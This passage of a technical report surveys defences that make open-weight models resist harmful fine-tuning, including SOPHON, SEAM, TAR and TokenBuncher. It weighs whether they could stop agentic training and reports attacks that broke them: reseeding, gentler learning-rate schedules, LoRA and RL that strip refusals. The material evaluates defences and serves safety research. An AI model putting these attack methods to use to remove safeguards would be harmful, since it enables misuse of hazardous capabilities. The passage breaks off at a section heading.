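where $\hat{y}_i$ is the probability the model gives to class $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. In ordinary training the predictions approach the answers, so the gradient shrinks and the model settles. In maximisation the gradient grows as the predictions get worse, and the error has no upper limit. Deng and colleagues found that the error jumped about, diverged or stopped being a number at all.

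They instead minimise inverse cross-entropy, $-\log(1 - \hat{y}_c)$, where $c$ is the correct class. Its gradient with respect to $z_c$ is $\hat{y}_c$, which approaches zero as the model gives the correct class less probability. A second loss trains the model towards giving every class equal probability. It needs no labels but suppresses every classification task on that data, including harmless ones. For diffusion models, which generate images by predicting noise and removing it, SOPHON pushes the predicted noise towards zero. Deng and colleagues used the two classifier losses more than 200 times without seeing any instability.

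### Fine-tuning attacks on SOPHON

The main experiments used CAFormer, a 54-million-parameter image classifier trained on photographs from ten easy categories. Deng and colleagues protected it against fine-tuning on five other datasets, one at a time, and then fine-tuned each protected model for 20 epochs. Every dataset has ten classes, so guessing would score about 10%.

| Restricted dataset | Trained from scratch | Original model, fine-tuned | SOPHON model, fine-tuned |
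|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 62.7% | 84.9% | 14.3% |
| CINIC (objects) | 51.3% | 74.4% | 8.8% |
| STL (objects) | 46.3% | 71.7% | 11.0% |
| MNIST (digits) | 98.4% | 99.0% | 11.8% |
| SVHN (digits) | 84.8% | 93.2% | 19.6% |

Protection lowered accuracy on the original photographs from 99.6% to between 96.2% and 97.8%. On CIFAR-10, the attacker did no better by replacing the final layer, whether they then trained only that layer or the whole network. Protection also worked on four other architectures, where the attacker reached at most 18.0% accuracy. Deng and colleagues then took a diffusion model trained on small pictures of objects and protected it against learning to generate faces. After 20 epochs on celebrity photographs, its error was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a model trained from scratch.

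Most of these attacks used the Momentum optimizer, one of several rules for turning gradients into weight updates. Adam and Adadelta, which adjust the learning rate during training, did much better against SOPHON. They reached 50.2% and 56.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 20 epochs and were still improving. After 30 more epochs they reached 75.6% and 78.8%, well above the about 64% that the same optimizers achieved from scratch. The overhead described in the abstract, comparable to or greater than training from scratch, fits the length of these attacks but not their final accuracy. Under the paper's definition, an attacker who beats training from scratch has partly succeeded.

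SOPHON's rehearsals all used Adam, so an unfamiliar optimizer cannot explain the failure. The length of the rehearsals is a likelier explanation, since each lasted 50 updates and the successful attacks lasted about 12,500. Rehearsing anything close to a full agentic training run would take far more compute, because a single trajectory can fill tens of thousands of tokens.

SOPHON still slowed the attack roughly fiftyfold, since an unprotected model passed 80% in its first epoch with either optimizer. The same slowdown would raise SERA's $2,000 cost to as much as $100,000. It is unknown whether the slowdown would carry over from small image classifiers to language models, which Deng and colleagues left to future work. Their design goals also do not include keeping the model trainable, so a SOPHON model that performs its original task well might still be hard to fine-tune for other harmless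 tasks.

### SEAM: making harmful training damage the model

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, made a version for language models called SEAM. Instead of trying to stop harmful training from working, SEAM makes it destroy the model's general ability. The developer computes one gradient, $g_a$, on harmful examples and another, $g_b$, on benign ones, and trains the model to minimise the cosine of the angle between them:

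$$\mathcal{L}_{sd}(\theta) = \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\lVert g_a \rVert\, \lVert g_b \rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. An attacker lowers the harmful error by moving the weights a small distance $\eta$ against $g_a$. The effect on the benign error $\mathcal{L}_b$ is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_b(\theta - \eta g_a) \approx \mathcal{L}_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_a \cdot g_b$$

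If the gradients oppose each other, $g_a \cdot g_b$ is negative and the benign error rises. The attacker's own optimizer does the damage.

The full objective is $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{ul} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{up} + \beta \mathcal{L}_{sd}$. The unlearning term $\mathcal{L}_{ul}$ makes the model worse at producing the harmful answers, so an attacker needs more training steps and damages the model more in the process. The term $\mathcal{L}_{up}$ trains the model to refuse the same harmful prompts, which also keeps it stable. Minimising the cosine in $\mathcal{L}_{sd}$ requires knowing how the gradients change as the weights change. The full matrix of second derivatives is far too large to compute, so SEAM estimates what it needs by changing the weights slightly and computing the gradients again.

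Wang and colleagues protected the chat version of Llama-2-7B in 500 updates, using 4,000 harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails and 4,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They then attacked it with 1,000 other harmful examples over 250 steps. In the table, harmfulness is a classifier's average rating of the model's answers, and ability is the average score on four general tests. The protected model's ability score started at 50.8%.

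| Learning rate | Harmfulness, unprotected | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, unprotected | Ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 47.3% | 2.6% | 51.7% | 47.9% |
| $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 77.5% | 3.1% | 50.6% | 42.7% |
| $8 \times 10^{-5}$ | 80.4% | 5.5% | 49.7% | 39.3% |
| $1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 78.8% | 0.2% | 49.8% | 25.8% |
| $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 79.5% | 0.0% | 50.2% | 26.6% |

At the two highest rates, the model answered with strings of "to", "the" and punctuation. Harmless fine-tuning still worked, and the protected model scored within two points of the original on movie-review sentiment, news topics and grade-school arithmetic.

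SEAM also has gaps. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its ability stays above 30%. Two of their own results on newer models meet this definition. The 3-billion-parameter Llama reached 17.5% harmfulness with 40.4% ability at one learning rate, and the 8-billion-parameter one reached 12.6% with 35.5% at another. A third result meets it too. When they trained SEAM on half of the BeaverTails categories and attacked it with the other half, harmfulness rose to 11.7% at the lowest learning rate and ability barely changed. These failures are narrow, and the unprotected models became far more harmful under the same attacks. But attackers can look for such settings, and Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, got SEAM models to comply without any training.

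The self-destruction deters attackers less than its name suggests. Wang and colleagues tried to repair a collapsed model with 50 epochs of further training, which raised its ability only from 24.5% to 25.8%. But an attacker would not need to repair the collapsed model, since they still have the original download and can start again from it with other settings.

### CTRAP and SDD

*CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines a rehearsal like SOPHON's with a collapse like SEAM's. During safety training, it simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the model so that, after such a step, it would predict the word "error" whatever the prompt. Averaged over three models and two kinds of attack, 4.0% of answers were harmful after fine-tuning, compared with 25.1% without the defence. However, harmful answers from the Gemma model increased from 2.7% to 11.3% as the attacker's data grew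 from 100 examples to 500. Yi and colleagues designed CTRAP for companies that fine-tune models on data their customers upload. Those companies control the learning rate, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can choose their own.

*SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses only SFT. It pairs harmful requests with good answers to unrelated questions, so a request for help with cyberbullying might get a short biography of J. K. Rowling. An attacker who trains the model to give harmful answers also trains it away from these good ones, and its general ability suffers. Fine-tuning on harmful data cut a protected Llama-2 chat model's score on the general exam MMLU from 47.0% to 29.3%, while harmless fine-tuning raised it slightly. SDD would be awkward to adapt to agency because it needs prompts that the released model should never answer properly, and a coding tool has to answer requests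 such as fixing a failing test.

### Whether agentic training would set off the trap

None of the experiments in these papers uses an agentic task. The language-model defences protect against training on harmful questions and answers, which differ from ordinary instructions in both subject and tone. Even so, when Wang and colleagues plotted gradients from the unprotected model, harmful and benign batches differed clearly along the main axis of variation but looked inseparable along the next two. SEAM made the two sets of gradients point in opposing directions.

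Training on coding trajectories should be harder to separate from ordinary coding training, because much of what it teaches is the same. Suppose that a share $\rho$ of the agentic gradient is just the coding gradient $g_b$, and the rest is a gradient $g_x$ for skills that only an agent needs, such as recovering from a failed command. Then

$$g_a \cdot g_b = \rho \lVert g_b \rVert^2 + (1-\rho)\, g_x \cdot g_b$$

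The trap works only if this is negative. With $\rho$ at 0.5, $g_x$ has to point against the coding gradient and be longer than it, and with $\rho$ at 0.8 it has to be more than four times as long. This could happen, because SEAM's unlearning term makes the model bad at the restricted data, which tends to enlarge the gradient on that data. But the same term would also push the model away from the coding skill that the two kinds of data share.

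A developer could avoid this conflict by setting agent trajectories against benign data that resembles them less than code does. SEAM worked about as well when Wang and colleagues replaced the Alpaca instructions with mathematics problems, so the choice of benign data seems flexible. Training on trajectories would then ruin the model's mathematics, and probably much else. But an honest user, such as a company fine-tuning the model on its own repositories and debugging conversations, might destroy its copy too, because this would move the weights in much the same direction as training an agent.

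The SEAM paper tests one such near miss. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the protected model on 2,000 harmless prompts that sound sensitive, and its ability rose slightly to 52.4%. This is mildly encouraging, but it was a weak test of the trap because they used LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Even openly harmful LoRA attacks had lowered ability only to between 43.6% and 48.6%, well short of a collapse.

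People who train agents may also mix in general data, as the ZGCM-1 developers did. This would offset some of the damage SEAM is meant to cause. When Wang and colleagues added benign training to the attack, at up to a fifth of the weight given to the harmful examples, harmfulness rose from 3.1% to 9.4% and ability recovered slightly. They did not try larger weights, and they leave to future work attacks designed to preserve the model's abilities. SEAM also assumes that the attacker uses SFT. A related method, TokenBuncher, is meant to make harmful RL self-destructive.

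If the trap worked, it would hurt an agent builder more than most attackers. Someone who wants insults or a crude phishing email can put up with a damaged model, but an agent depends on general ability at every step. The overlap between agentic and ordinary skill therefore makes the trap more effective, although it also makes it harder to set. With little compute, a developer could get an early indication of whether the trap can be set by measuring the angle between the gradients of agent trajectories and of ordinary coding conversations in an existing open model, before and after SEAM training.

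## TAR: training against simulated fine-tuning attacks

SOPHON's training against simulated attacks protected small image classifiers but failed on a language model. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model. Despite heavy tuning, the protected model scored 27.2% on general exam questions, where guessing scores 25%. Their own method, TAR (tampering attack resistance), also simulates attacks during training but scores the attacks differently. The TAR model scored 54.7% on the same questions, compared with 67.3% for the unprotected Llama. Outside researchers have since tested TAR several times and found it less tamper-resistant than first reported.

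### How TAR works

TAR starts with an ordinary unlearning step called Random Mapping. Unlike RMU, Random Mapping gives each token its own fixed random vector and pushes the activations on forbidden text towards these vectors in every layer. It cut Llama's WMDP-Bio score from 70.5% to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks brought the score back to 61.6% on average when the step was used on its own, which made it about as fragile as RMU.

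The second stage makes the safeguard harder to remove. It repeats these steps 750 times:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would. For biology there are six simulated attackers, which combine three choices of data with two learning rates.
2. At regular points during the attack, such as every fourth step, test the copy on forbidden text that the attacker did not train on. The result is the tamper-resistance loss.
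3. Average the gradients of these losses, and add the gradient of a retain loss on harmless text.
4. Discard the copy and use the combined gradient to update the original weights.

As a formula, TAR looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\lambda_{TR}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{TR}(\text{attack}(\theta);\, \mathcal{D}_{TR})\big] + \lambda_{retain}\; \mathcal{L}_{retain}(\theta;\, \mathcal{D}_{retain})$$

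where $\text{attack}(\theta)$ stands for the weights after the simulated attack. Like SOPHON, TAR approximates the gradient. It writes the attacked weights as $\theta' = \theta + \delta$ and treats the change $\delta$ as a constant, so a gradient computed at $\theta'$ applies directly to $\theta$.

The retain loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{retain} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{retain}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{LM}(\theta, x) + \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_{G_0}}(x) \rVert_2^2\big]$$

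$\mathcal{L}_{LM}$ is the usual error in predicting the next token. The other part penalises any change in the activations $h$ on harmless text from their values just after Random Mapping.

The choice of tamper-resistance loss makes the biggest difference. Henderson and colleagues' MLAC maximises the attacker's error, and when Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the error explode in the first few steps of the attack. After that the error fell again, so an attacker only had to keep going. TAR maximises the entropy of the copy's predictions instead:

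$$H(p) = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability that the model gives to token $v$. Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely, so training cannot push it towards infinity. For Llama's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the maximum is about 11.76. By the end of TAR training, the entropy of the simulated attackers' copies stayed close to that maximum for all 64 steps.

When Tamirisa and colleagues left out Random Mapping, the model started at 47.3% on WMDP-Bio, and the attacks lowered its score to 35.5%. The rehearsals therefore supply nearly all of the resistance, by making an attack damage the model. The general exam scores support this, since wherever the score on forbidden questions stayed low after an attack, the score on ordinary questions was low too. In effect, TAR produces a self-destructing model, much as SEAM does.

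The simulated attacks also account for most of TAR's compute. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 48,000 attack steps in total on eight A100 GPUs. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, estimated that 1,000 attack steps of this size on the same model take about $9 \times 10^{17}$ arithmetic operations. By that figure, the simulated attacks took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations, or 12 hours if the GPUs ran at 40% of peak speed. This is a small amount of compute, though it is almost fifty times what an attacker uses to train for 1,000 steps.

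### From 5,000 steps to 500

In the first version of their paper, from August 2024, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues tested TAR against 28 fine-tuning attacks with different settings. Most ran for 1,000 steps and some for 5,000. On average, the attacks raised the protected model's score on WMDP-Bio only from 24.0% to 31.3%, while models with four other defences ended between 57% and 60%. The researchers acknowledged one weakness, to light fine-tuning methods such as LoRA.

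In the 2025 version, Tamirisa and colleagues report 26 attacks of 500 steps each and change the number of steps in the abstract from thousands to hundreds. They explain in an appendix that they had found two mistakes.

The order of the training examples can change how an attack goes, so a fair test shuffles them afresh. A widely used software library had overridden the random seeds that Tamirisa and colleagues chose, so their test attacks used only orders already used in TAR's simulated attacks during training. With new orders, the attacker's error stayed high for about 500 steps and then varied widely from run to run. Tamirisa and colleagues reduced the number of steps they claimed TAR could withstand to the range where the results were consistent.

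The other mistake was in the retain data. A set of ordinary instructions, included to preserve the model's general abilities, contained a lot of the biology that TAR was trying to remove. The protected model scored about as well as guessing on the standard test, which looks at the answer letter the model rates most likely out of four. But Qi and colleagues had noticed that it got more than 45% right when they put the same questions in Llama's chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the written replies. Tamirisa and colleagues announced a corrected model, TAR-Bio-v2, in their code repository on 14 October 2024 and asked evaluators to use it.

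The corrected model stays near chance in both formats, but several attacks in the 2025 paper still broke it. Of the 26 attacks on biology, 18 left its score at 30% or below, two raised it to 43% and 44%, and six raised it to between 52% and 68%. Of those six attacks, two used LoRA, two used a very low learning rate, and two repeatedly lowered and raised the learning rate. TAR's training had included none of these methods, because its simulated attacks all used full fine-tuning at one of two fixed learning rates.

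TAR seems to protect mainly against the kinds of attack simulated during its training. An early version was vulnerable to attacks that trained partly on harmless text and partly on forbidden text, scoring 58.7% afterward. After Tamirisa and colleagues added such an attack to the simulations, the score fell to 29.7%. Lengthening the simulated attacks from 8 steps to 16, 32 and 64 also helped, with each increase keeping the attacker's error high for longer. A developer can therefore increase resistance by using more compute, but has to guess which attacks to simulate.

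### Small changes that defeated the corrected model

Qi and colleagues tested the corrected model with attacks of 1,000 steps, a length the original claims covered. They began by repeating three of the original attacks with the original code, five times each, changing only the random seed. The first version of the TAR paper had reported scores near 25% for two of these attacks and about 45% for the third. In the reruns, the best of the five attempts passed 60% for all three, so an attacker could beat the defence by repeating an attack with different seeds.

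They then made the attacks more reliable by running them in a widely used training program instead of the original custom code. A gentler learning-rate schedule, which they arrived at by looking at why TAR works, helped more and recovered most of the lost accuracy every time. When an ordinary attack begins, the gradients are enormous, and the first few updates seem to change the weights so much that the model breaks. Smaller updates at the start avoid this, and the attacker's error then falls smoothly to almost zero. Standard techniques for stabilising training may therefore be enough to defeat TAR, and people who train agents already use them routinely.

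The 26 attacks in the 2025 paper do not include that schedule, but some use a very low learning rate, and these brought the score to 60% and 61% within 500 steps. Rosati and colleagues later needed as few as 66 steps to bring a TAR model to 60%.

Qi and colleagues also recovered most of the biology score by fine-tuning only on the harmless retain set, which means much of the knowledge was still in the weights. Their attacks took at most $2.5 \times 10^{18}$ operations, which one H100 GPU running at 40% of its peak speed could do in less than two hours for a few dollars.

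RepNoise failed in much the same way. Its published tests used the attack data in a fixed order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran each attack five times, the most successful attacks at two of the three learning rates made the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one.

The corrected TAR model had also lost much more ability than the exam scores suggested:

| Test | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | With TAR |
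|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general exam) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 56.1% | 24.9% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests answered) | 22.2% | 32.2% |

The model often wrote nonsense mid-answer. When asked "What is microbiology?", it produced a string of code fragments and words from several languages. Although TAR had targeted only hazardous biology, the model's score for writing short programs fell by more than half. This would make it useless for coding, although its drop of about 11 points on MMLU looks tolerable.

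### Advice on evaluation

Qi and colleagues turn these failures into a checklist. Defenders should repeat each attack with several seeds and report the worst result, because they cannot control which seed an attacker uses. They should run the attacks with established software and test the protected model on a wide range of ordinary tasks. Before claiming to have removed knowledge, they should change the prompt format and fine-tune on unrelated data to see whether the knowledge comes back.

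The worst result matters because an average depends on which attacks the tester includes. In the first TAR paper, 20 of the 28 attacks on biology were variations of fine-tuning on the same dataset. LoRA broke the defence but accounted for only two attacks, so it barely affected the average, even though an attacker would choose it.

They also recommend that defenders either search the whole range of attacks they claim to resist or narrow the claim. Their example of a narrow claim is the rating of burglary-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating means the safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A comparable claim about agency might be that a model stays below a certain score on SWE-bench Verified after $10,000 of SFT on public trajectories. Anyone could check this, and a regulator could decide whether $10,000 was enough.

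### Retests in 2026

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed much of this advice on a larger scale. They ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five models with published defences, and tried 40 settings for each pair of attack and model. The attacks included fine-tuning on harmless data, training on harmful answers, and altering the model's internal activations. The team rated replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly the model complied. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, because a broken model can comply without being useful.

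Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 for harmfulness after at least one attack. The TAR model's worst-case score was 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended Llama, but before any attack it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the original. Of that loss, 0.08 came from not answering in the requested format and the rest from wrong answers. Hossain and colleagues also applied TAR themselves to three models. It lowered average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one and had no effect on the other two.

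Because the default settings might have been a poor fit for these models, TAR was tuned against a deliberately weak attack of at most 64 steps, with harmful examples making up 2% of the data. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, tuning lowered harmfulness after this attack from 0.39 to 0.22. After the full-strength attack, harmfulness was still at least 0.82 on every model. TAR may thus offer some protection against accidental misuse, but little against people who deliberately train agents.

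TAMPERBENCH measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, while most of TAR's claims concern knowledge. But TAR's own results on refusal were already weak. In the 2025 paper, jailbreak prompts worked 63.9% of the time on the TAR model after fine-tuning attacks, compared with 72.5% on the ordinary Llama. Before any attack, they worked more often on the TAR model (31.4%) than on the ordinary Llama (14.7%). A tendency to pursue goals is closer to a behaviour such as refusal than to a set of facts, so these figures may be more relevant to agency than TAR's results on knowledge.

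Both papers still assume that an attacker will mostly train the model. Kuo and colleagues attacked both TAR and SEAM without any training and found both susceptible. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues more generally that people who run a model on their own hardware may not need to change its weights, because manipulating its prompts or internal activations takes far fewer resources. Tamirisa and colleagues had excluded prompt-based attacks from the threats TAR should withstand.

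The obvious way to attack a tool-only model without training it is to use a scaffold. Someone who runs the model in a hundred-line loop and asks it to fix a bug has not changed the weights, so TAR's defense against fine-tuning has no effect. A developer would need to know how well the model acts in the best available scaffold before measuring how much further training improves it. If the model is already a fair agent without further training, resistance to training can only keep it from becoming a good one.

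### What a TAR for agency would need

To make a model resist being trained into an agent, TAR would have to simulate the training that produces agents: SFT on trajectories, RL on tasks with tools, or one followed by the other. Simulating an attack that takes less compute would be risky, because TAR's protection did not carry over from full fine-tuning to LoRA even when both used the same biology texts.

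The developer would also need to choose what to measure after each simulated attack. For biology, TAR used the entropy of the attacked copy's predictions on forbidden passages. Using the same loss on agent trajectories would teach the copy to write random commands, and the damage would probably spread to the model's ordinary coding skills. The success rate on held-out tasks would measure agency better, but it has no direct gradient, so the developer would have to estimate one from many additional attempts.

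Honest users could also trigger the defense. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the biology-protected model on economics texts, which raised its score on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7% and left its WMDP-Bio score near 30%. But they warn that users whose data contains some of the forbidden material may end up with a poor model. If the defense targeted agency instead, a company fine-tuning on its own debugging conversations could hardly avoid including such material.

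Rehearsals of agentic training would be far more expensive than TAR's. TAR trained on passages of about 256 tokens, 64 at a time. For a rough comparison, suppose that a trajectory averages 32,000 tokens and that one RL step uses 64 tasks with eight attempts at each. Generating a token takes about a third of the arithmetic that training on it does. With TAR's 750 rehearsals of 64 steps, the totals would be:

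| Rehearsed attack | Tokens per step | Total tokens | Compute relative to TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on short passages (TAR) | 16,000 | 0.8 billion | 1 |
| SFT on trajectories | 2 million | 98 billion | 125 |
| RL with tools | 16 million | 790 billion | about 1,300 |

SERA's budget comes to about $2 per GPU-hour. At that price, and with GPUs as fast as those in the TAR estimate, the rehearsals for an 8-billion-parameter model would cost about $25,000 with SFT on trajectories and $250,000 with RL. A 32-billion-parameter model would cost four times as much. These estimates are low, because GPUs generate text much less efficiently than they train on it, and because the 25 million attempts with RL would each need a working computer environment. Still, a company that can pretrain a strong model could afford the rehearsals.

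Time would be a bigger obstacle. Each RL step starts from the weights the previous step produced, and each rehearsal starts from the model as the last rehearsal left it, so the 48,000 steps must run one after another. A step of TAR's SFT takes about a second on eight GPUs, but an RL step cannot finish until the agents have run their commands and waited for the results. If each RL step takes ten minutes, the rehearsals would take 333 days, and adding GPUs would hardly shorten them.

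Even then, simulating 64 steps of fine-tuning might not be enough. In TAR, training against simulated attacks of that length gave consistent protection for about 500 steps against similar attacks. The 100 billion tokens of SFT in the Lightning experiment would take nearly 50,000 steps at 2 million tokens per step.

A developer could save most of this time by simulating only the warm start, since RL needs some successful attempts to learn from. But this would protect only a model that solved almost no agentic tasks as released. A good coding tool would probably already solve some in a simple scaffold, and an attacker could start RL from those successes.

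## TokenBuncher: a defence aimed at reinforcement learning

SEAM and TAR are designed to resist attackers who use SFT. An attacker who uses RL needs no example answers, only tasks and a way to score attempts. *TOKEN BUNCHER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares SFT and RL as attacks on small open-weight models, then introduces TokenBuncher, a defence against RL.

### RL and SFT as attacks

Feng and colleagues attacked three chat models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with SFT and RL, running each method for roughly the same time on the same two GPUs. Both attacks used harmful requests from BeaverTails. SFT trained the models on the dataset's harmful answers to those requests. RL instead used a small classifier to score how harmful each of the model's own attempts was.

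The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The harmful score is the share of answers to the 313 dangerous requests in StrongREJECT that a separate classifier judged unsafe. WMDP-evil is a set of WMDP questions that Feng and colleagues rewrote so that the asker states a malicious purpose. A safe model refuses most of them, so it gets a low score.

| Attack | Harmful score | Grade-school arithmetic | WMDP-evil |
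|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 89.4% | 15.0% |
| SFT, learning rate $10^{-6}$ | 30.0% | 87.6% | 30.4% |
| SFT, $10^{-5}$ | 65.5% | 33.2% | 52.1% |
| SFT, $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 68.1% | 49.4% | 11.8% |
| RL | 78.6% | 89.2% | 65.3% |

SFT made the model either somewhat harmful or bad at arithmetic, depending on the learning rate. RL made it more harmful than SFT did at any learning rate, without affecting its arithmetic. The RL attack took 100 steps and 1.67 GPU-hours. RL attacks can also need very little data. *Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper on deceiving people who strip safety training from open models, mentions one that works with a single unlabelled prompt.

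RL probably does less damage because the model learns from its own attempts. Each update makes some of the model's existing responses more likely and others less likely, and a small penalty discourages drift from the original model. SFT makes the model copy someone else's text, including its style and mistakes, so training on better answers than those in BeaverTails might have narrowed the gap between SFT and RL. Agent builders already have good trajectories to copy, and we can't predict the effect of SFT on those from the collapse in arithmetic seen here.

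### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

OpenAI also chose RL when it simulated an attack on gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. For biology, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on question sets that included laboratory protocols with errors inserted by another model. Its scores rose substantially during training, partly because it stopped refusing to answer. OpenAI's closed model o3 still beat it on every internal biology test except one, where gpt-oss led by a point. On tests by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and, with browsing, scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, an existing open-weight model.

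RL achieved much less in hacking. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string. Its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and OpenAI reports that it scored 3 points below o3. No model could complete any of five simulated network intrusions without help. SFT on successful runs by a precursor of o3 did not help either, and none of the other methods they tried added more than four points.

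Most of the remaining failures had little to do with hacking. The model misjudged time limits, made malformed tool calls and gave up on promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that more training on hacking did little to fix these problems, because gpt-oss had already had extensive agentic training. As released, it solved 62.4% of SWE-bench Verified.

Wallace and colleagues' result therefore shows how little RL adds to a model that is already an agent. A tool-only model would start with much weaker agentic skills, so RL could improve it more easily, but they did not try the same RL on a version of gpt-oss without agentic training. They may also have underestimated the worst case for gpt-oss because they used simple scaffolds. OpenAI turned down a recommendation from its outside reviewers to use stronger scaffolding in every test.

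### When RL has nothing to learn from

In RL, the model learns from differences between attempts, which gives a defender something to aim at. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm Feng and colleagues used most, has the model attempt each task $K$ times and compares each attempt's reward $R_k$ with the group's average:

$$\hat{A}_k = \frac{R_k - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the average of the group's rewards, $\sigma_R$ is their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread around that average, and $\hat{A}_k$ is the attempt's advantage. Training raises the probability of every token in an attempt with a positive advantage and lowers it for attempts with a negative one. If one attempt out of eight passes a test and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the successful attempt gets an advantage of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38, so training pushes the model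 strongly towards what the successful attempt did.

If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every $R_k - \bar{R}$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. It makes no difference whether they all failed or all succeeded. When each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, a group of eight contains both successes and failures with probability

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

| Success rate | Groups that give a signal | Attempts needed per useful group |
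|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1,004 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 104 |
| 5% | 33.7% | 24 |
| 20% | 83.2% | 10 |

A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts thus takes about a hundred times as much compute to train, per useful group, as one that succeeds once in five. At the lower success rate, an agent whose attempts run to 32,000 tokens must generate 32 million tokens for each group that gives a signal.

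Agent builders face this problem even when a model has no defence, and they have ordinary ways around it. A warm start raises the success rate before RL begins. Starting with easier tasks also raises it, and the builder can move on to harder ones later. Partial credit, such as the share of tests passed, makes some failures score better than others. A tool-only model that relies on a very low success rate would need to keep it low despite all of these methods.

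A defender can also make a model's attempts so alike that they all receive the same score, even on a finely graded scale. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2025) trains models to answer harmful requests with short refusals that give an attacker nothing to reward. After 200 steps of RL, its protected models scored at most 2 for harm on a ten-point scale, while ordinary models reached 7 to 9 within 50 steps. TokenBuncher extends this idea.

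### How TokenBuncher works

TAR trains a model so that an attack raises the model's entropy until it writes nonsense. TokenBuncher instead lowers the released model's entropy on harmful requests, so that the model assigns almost all the probability to one refusal and repeated attempts produce nearly identical responses.

Feng and colleagues prove that low entropy limits how fast RL can change a model. Let $\pi$ be the model's probabilities for its possible answers. For an answer $y$, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the model's raw scores is $e_y - \pi$, where $e_y$ has a 1 in the position of $y$ and 0 everywhere else. Averaged over the answers the model would itself produce, the squared length of this vector is

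$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\lVert e_y - \pi \rVert^2 = 1 - \sum_y \pi(y)^2 \le H(\pi)$$

It follows that

$$\lVert \nabla_\theta J(\theta) \rVert \le C\sqrt{\bar{H}(\pi_\theta)}$$

where $J$ is the attacker's objective, $\bar{H}$ is the average entropy over the attacker's requests, and $C$ depends on the network and the largest possible reward. As the entropy approaches zero, so does the gradient, whatever the attacker chooses to reward. The proof assumes that the model is still close to where the attack began.

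The same expression shows why this gives no protection against SFT, where $y$ comes from the attacker's examples and not from the model. A model certain enough of refusing to stall RL gives the attacker's answer almost no probability, so $e_y - \pi$ is about as long as it can be and SFT gets a full-sized gradient.

Minimising entropy directly on a set of harmful requests, the obvious way to lower it, only partly protected Qwen2.5-7B. When Feng and colleagues attacked the defended model with RL, its harmful score still reached 42.5%, compared with 78.6% without the defence. Most of the model's responses were refusals, but a few responses to requests outside the defender's set were not, and RL amplified those.

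TokenBuncher uses RL to make the low entropy carry over to new requests. It rewards an answer $y$ to a request $q$ according to the kind of request:

$$R(q,y) = \begin{cases} -\bar{H}\big(p_\theta(y \mid q)\big) & \text{if } q \text{ is harmful} \\ -D_{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid q)\,\Vert\, p_{ref}(\cdot \mid q)\big) & \text{if } q \text{ is benign} \end{cases}$$

Training rewards the model for being more certain of each token when a request is harmful, and for staying close to the original model's predictions, as measured by the KL divergence $D_{KL}$, when a request is benign. Because the model generates its own answers during training, it encounters its rare lapses and learns to avoid them. In an early version of the paper, this training took 200 steps and 10,000 harmful requests. The developer doesn't need harmful answers or a harm classifier.

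Low entropy alone would leave the harmful knowledge in place. The tokens of a harmful answer have tiny probabilities, but the sensible ones still rank above the senseless ones, so an attacker who shifts probability away from the refusal gets a coherent answer. A second component, the Token Noiser, adds random noise to the probabilities of these unlikely tokens on harmful requests. Nobody notices the noise in normal use because the model almost never picks these tokens, but an attacker who raises their probabilities also amplifies the noise and gets gibberish.

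### Results against four RL algorithms

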